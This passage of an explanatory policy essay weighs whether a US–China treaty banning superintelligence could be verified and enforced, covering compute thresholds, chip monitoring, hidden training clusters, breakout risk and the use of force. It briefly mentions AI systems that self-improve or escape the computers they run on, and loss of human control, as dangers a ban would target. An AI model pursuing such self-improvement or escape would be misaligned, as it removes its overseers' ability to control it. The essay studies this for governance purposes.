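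Leahy's legal definition of superintelligence would also need revising. He told Modern CTO that ControlAI borrowed it from a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. By his summary, it covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. Beijing would presumably want its own government included. That would be easy to change, but the current wording shows that ControlAI has so far been drafting for Congress, where a ban has to start, rather than for China.

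Salib and Goldstein's argument is a good reason to prefer Leahy's kind of deal to Amodei's. But an equal treaty would require more of the United States than of China, because the United States would have to give up its lead. The argument therefore does nothing to persuade Americans who think that lead keeps them safe.

### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Many China specialists think Beijing is less interested in superintelligence than in putting AI to practical use. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi expects AI to help a huge range of industries. China's biggest AI policy of recent years is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Sheehan said people in the United States take every new result as a sign of whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders look at the evidence without a conclusion about AGI already in mind. He said AI is still "far and away"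 the technology they care about most.

The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) similarly describes China using AI for practical problems such as labour shortages. Xi has also set out a plan to make China the world's top AI provider, but a country can sell AI worldwide without building a superintelligence. In CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*, the host, Sebastian Mallaby, compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

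Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than this suggests. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention. Zhipu, another laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he describes himself as an outlier.

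These accounts are compatible, because the state can plan for factories while some of its companies aim at AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence far beyond it. If so, they could work towards self-improving systems without expecting the result Leahy fears, and might produce it before anyone in Beijing had decided to race.

Beijing's interest in deployment is partly good news for a treaty. If China mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and laboratories, it would lose little from a ban, since Leahy would leave most of those uses alone. In the worked example's terms, a mutual halt would then be worth nearly as much to China as victory, so it would have little reason to cheat. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds, in an essay that Thompson quotes, that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through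 robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect it to come suddenly, through rapid advances in software. She suggests that each side imagines the route that suits it, since China has factories but too few chips and the United States has the reverse.

If Qian is right, limits on automated AI research would hinder the American route more than the Chinese one, though they would still affect Zhipu. Leahy told Modern CTO that AI building other AI is one of the most important precursors to regulate, and a model that trains itself is an obvious example.

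A government that does not expect superintelligence has little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it. It might sign a declaration that requires little of it, then refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Or it might agree to inspections in return for concessions, most obviously an end to American chip controls. The US government would then have to decide whether it feared superintelligence enough to lift them.

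Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and he says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept too. If China's leaders share that doubt, they have less reason to fear that the United States will build superintelligence first, and less to gain from building it first themselves. Bessent, by contrast, has said that it would be all over if the United States lost AI to China. The fear that drives a race may therefore be stronger in Washington than in Beijing.

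### Would China keep its word?

A government that signed because it had little to lose from the ban could change its mind once it had more to lose. Suppose a Chinese laboratory came close to a self-improving system after ten uneventful years under a treaty. China's leaders would then have to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether they really believed that nobody could control the result. Nobody could predict that decision from the fact that China signed in 2027. Agreement from a government that fears loss of control is worth much more than agreement from one that merely has other priorities, even though the second may be easier to get.

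ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty that would block the technical routes to superintelligence. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique written for a policy exercise run by the research group Apart, concludes that the treaty would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work.

One-party rule could help or hurt a treaty. If the Chinese leadership wanted to stop Zhipu or DeepSeek, it could do so faster than an American president could stop OpenAI, and no court would block it. But no court, opposition party or free press could hold the leadership itself to the treaty, or reveal that it had started a secret project. Beijing would have its own doubts about Washington, because a new president might withdraw from what the last one signed. Each government would therefore want to see for itself what the other was building.

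## Could a treaty like those on nuclear or chemical weapons work?

Leahy told the two Canadian committees that attempting to build superintelligence should be illegal, and that police and armed forces are the only institutions strong enough to enforce this. He told the House of Commons committee that governments should also monitor precursors such as recursive self-improvement. He wants an international "trust-but-verify regime" in which governments use sanctions "or other means" against countries that do not comply. He told the Senate committee that governments should also reserve a right of self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction.

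Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust but verify" to Mikhail Gorbachev during the nuclear talks of the 1980s. Leahy did not tell the committees who would inspect what, so the details of inspection have to come from other people's plans.

One of these is *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's staff wrote before Leahy joined them. Its plan has three phases. Countries would first pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undermining those laws, and finally work out the science of powerful AI that people can control. The early laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on, and require a licence for models above a certain size. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who makes a rival proposal in *Keep the Future Human*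 (2023), describes the plan as more centralised than his own, because it sends all frontier development through a single international body.

The ban on AI improving AI is the hardest of these rules to define. When a reader of *A Narrow Path* called it too onerous, ControlAI replied that it covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not software that people write. Another reader pointed out that this includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. AI companies already use such systems to help build the next ones, so the rule would ban a routine practice.

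### What happened to earlier treaties

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful treaty Leahy cites. Every country eventually ratified its ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the ozone layer is recovering. Governments report their own production, and scientists check the total by measuring CFC levels in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to be making almost none. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

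That episode is encouraging about China, but it depended on a gas that can be detected from another country. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable. Manufacturers also found substitutes for CFCs, which made the ban cheap. Leahy might consider today's AI an adequate substitute for superintelligence, but companies that expect superintelligence to cure diseases and earn trillions of dollars will not.

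The 1987 nuclear treaty was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and permanently monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

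The INF Treaty shows that bitter rivals will admit each other's inspectors and destroy weapons they already have. But it lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. The United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia of violating it. Europe could survive that delay because a few extra missiles were not decisive, but a country violating a superintelligence treaty could have enough time in five years to build superintelligence.

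Alfour told the House of Commons committee that countries should treat superintelligence like dangerous nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, by prohibiting the worst outright and regulating the materials that lead to them. Leahy's own comparisons were with the ozone treaty, nuclear power and nuclear arms, though the "weapons of mass destruction" he mentioned to the senators include chemical weapons.

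The two conventions behind Alfour's comparison are a useful test of inspections because only one has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

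The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. The inspectors were much less effective at finding undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the inspectorate later found that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

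A ban on superintelligence would have to do better than any of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea withdrew and built one. The world has survived those failures, but if Leahy is right about loss of control, it could not survive a single failure of a ban on superintelligence.

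### What inspectors could count

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff expect superintelligence built by present methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty is the most detailed design for the kind of regime Leahy describes, although it is not his. It relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs almost all the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

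Large data centres are also hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, notes that they use as much power as small cities. Miotti (2026) adds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity too. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

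Under MIRI's draft, each country would move every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored site. The limits on training count the total number of calculations:

- Below 10²² calculations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors watch the run.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train at all.

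MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run on site, and could pause it if the results alarmed them.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as these limits would allow. People could keep using existing models, but they could train new ones of that size only with authorisation, for narrow purposes such as medicine. Under rules like MIRI's, most of the progress that Leahy still wants from AI would have to come from specialised systems and better uses of old models.

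The chip limit would make cheating with a small hidden cluster slow. If each H100 does about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. To get there much sooner, a cheat would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years of this, the same hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. A few months later, the run would need fewer than 10²² calculations, so it would not require a permit. The estimate dates from 2024, before AI systems were doing much AI research, so progress may now be faster.

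### What they could not count

Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. Leahy conceded much of this in December, when the MP Abdelhaq Sari objected that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can spread anywhere. He answered that data centres are easier to track than openly released models, and that governments have had little success with export controls on software, according to openparliament.ca. Alfour told the same hearing that governments should limit the open release of models because nobody can take back a model once it is released.

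To close the gap, MIRI's draft would have governments ban research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems and on ways of spreading training across scattered computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but believe a limit on chips alone would fail. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, so intelligence agencies could keep track of them, inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report them.

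This half of the treaty looks much more like the biological convention than the chemical one. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on banned biological weapons for almost two decades, and outsiders learned the program's scale mainly from defectors. A small group with a good idea would be harder to find than a program that size, and AI systems that can do research could replace many of the people inspectors would want to interview.

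Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that governments had to stop before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models. According to Amodei, AI systems were helping to build their successors by the summer of 2026. If so, a treaty that took effect in 2027 would need these more intrusive controls from the start. Aguirre's proposal includes some of them, because it caps how fast AI systems run as well as the size of their training.

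Verification could therefore work well for large data centres that aren't hidden, and for a few years it might keep anyone without such a data centre from building superintelligence. It can't support a permanent ban unless governments also slow algorithmic progress, and verifying that would depend on informants and luck.

### Is breakout too easy?

Aschenbrenner objects that any country could dash for superintelligence before the others could respond. He adds in *Situational Awareness* that disarmament has gone badly before in periods of rapid technological change, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and a naval race followed. MIRI lists the same treaty among its precedents.

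Scher and colleagues accept that breakout would be quick if countries kept their chips. A government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. If countries scrapped their chips and chip factories, one that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would also lose the AI they use now. The draft lets countries keep their chips, and Leahy, who does not campaign against data centres, accepts the same risk.

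The less dangerous governments think superintelligence is, the better the inspections must be. In the earlier worked example, with a 30% chance of losing control, a country could expect 70 if it alone cheated, 50 from a mutual halt and 38.5 from a race. Suppose the others have a chance d of catching it in time to restart the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 70(1−d) + 38.5d, which is less than the 50 from a halt if d is above about 63%. If governments put the chance of losing control at only 10%, d must be about 99%.

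Good inspections can therefore make up for moderate disagreement about the danger. But no inspection agency is 99% reliable, so Aschenbrenner's objection still holds for a treaty between governments that expect to keep control.

The calculation also assumes that the others can catch up after they detect the cheating. That would be harder for China. By Epoch AI's figures, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months. China could link several sites together, but it would still have more reason than the United States to fear a sudden breakout. A treaty that left the chips where they are might therefore have to monitor American data centres more closely or shut some of them.

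### Would development move somewhere else?

Senator Duncan Wilson told Leahy that stopping the companies would be like squeezing Jell-O, because they would move to countries willing to "throw caution to the wind". Leahy replied that the United States and its allies would set up the regime first and then try to bring in potentially hostile countries. He admitted this would not rule out rogue actors, so he wants to keep the option of self-defence.

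Control of the chip supply is a better answer than Leahy's. A company can move its staff and model files to a lax country in a day, but it can't move a data centre, and the treaty's members would control nearly all the chips it would need to build another. MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries that don't join, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Scher and colleagues still think a deal between the United States and China alone would give them only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the two would have to press everyone else to join.

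Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who testified beside Leahy, said of coordination between governments, "I don't see that happening across the board." She would start with like-minded countries and compatible laws requiring companies to assess and manage the risks of their products. She agreed with Leahy that some uses of AI should be "no-go zones", because managing a risk means accepting that things will sometimes go wrong. Her approach is easier to begin, but like-minded countries do not include China, so it could only be a first step towards what Leahy wants.

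ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes a similar sequence, in which countries ban superintelligence at home first and then build pressure for a treaty. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. That is real support, but British and Canadian lawmakers can't stop a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou. ControlAI most needs domestic bans in the United States and China, which would give up more than other countries by adopting them.

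### Should governments build an off-switch first?

A week before Leahy's December testimony, MIRI's chief executive told the same committee that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible. As the MP Luc Thériault summarised it to Leahy, MIRI therefore wanted governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI together later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which would work by restricting access to chips or by building limits into the hardware.

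Leahy said he did not know the specific proposal but saw a lot of value in stop buttons, mostly for social and political reasons. He recalled asking someone at a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers. The person said no, because nobody there knew where they all were. Leahy objected to waiting, because people might not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late to press a stop button. Scher and colleagues agree that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they want the limits in force early.

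The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because governments would need to find the chips, station inspectors and agree on who gives the order whether they meant to halt now or later. It is easier to win support for an off-switch than for a ban, because an off-switch is worth building even for those who expect never to use it. But somebody would have to decide to use it when the newest models were at their most profitable, and a government that had put off that decision once could easily do so again.

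The other difficulty is that treaties can take years to negotiate. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They gave themselves two years to do it but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. Leahy told the senators in April that most experts expect superintelligence within two to five years.

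His ozone example, the Montreal Protocol, also took 13 years from the first alarm, when chemists warned about CFCs in 1974. Progress sped up after scientists reported the ozone hole, and governments signed the treaty two years later. MIRI likewise expects a crisis or near miss to create political will suddenly, and proposes to prepare for it in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September fits an early stage of this plan, but nothing yet corresponds to the later stages.

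### Could enforcement start a war?

Leahy's right of self-defence is the most dangerous part of his proposal, and he did not tell the senators what would trigger it. MIRI's more specific draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after other methods fail. The attacker must explain itself publicly, limit how much it harms bystanders and stop once the forbidden work stops.

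Such strikes do not always lead to war. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq did not retaliate, although it moved its nuclear programme underground. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. This kind of mistake would be easier to make with AI, because a data centre running a forbidden training job looks exactly like one answering customers' questions from the outside.

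Threatening force against China or the United States is barely credible. Both have nuclear weapons, and a government that bombed the other's data centres would risk the kind of catastrophe it was trying to prevent. The draft's procedures would be little help in such a dispute. The council that approves challenge inspections would at first consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. A version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says its writers are "not well-versed in international law" (If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*).

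As Katzke and Futerman argued, racing without a treaty could also start a war. Even Aschenbrenner, who opposes relying on a treaty, expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes as countries near superintelligence. A treaty with inspectors would give a frightened government something to try before launching missiles. But it would also define what counts as a violation, and a government that had publicly promised to treat violations as a threat to its citizens' lives might find it hard to back down.

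Sanctions and, as a last resort, force could plausibly hold smaller countries to a ban. The deterrent for the United States and China would be knowing that if one resumed development, the other would too. That threat works only on a government that prefers the ban to a renewed race.
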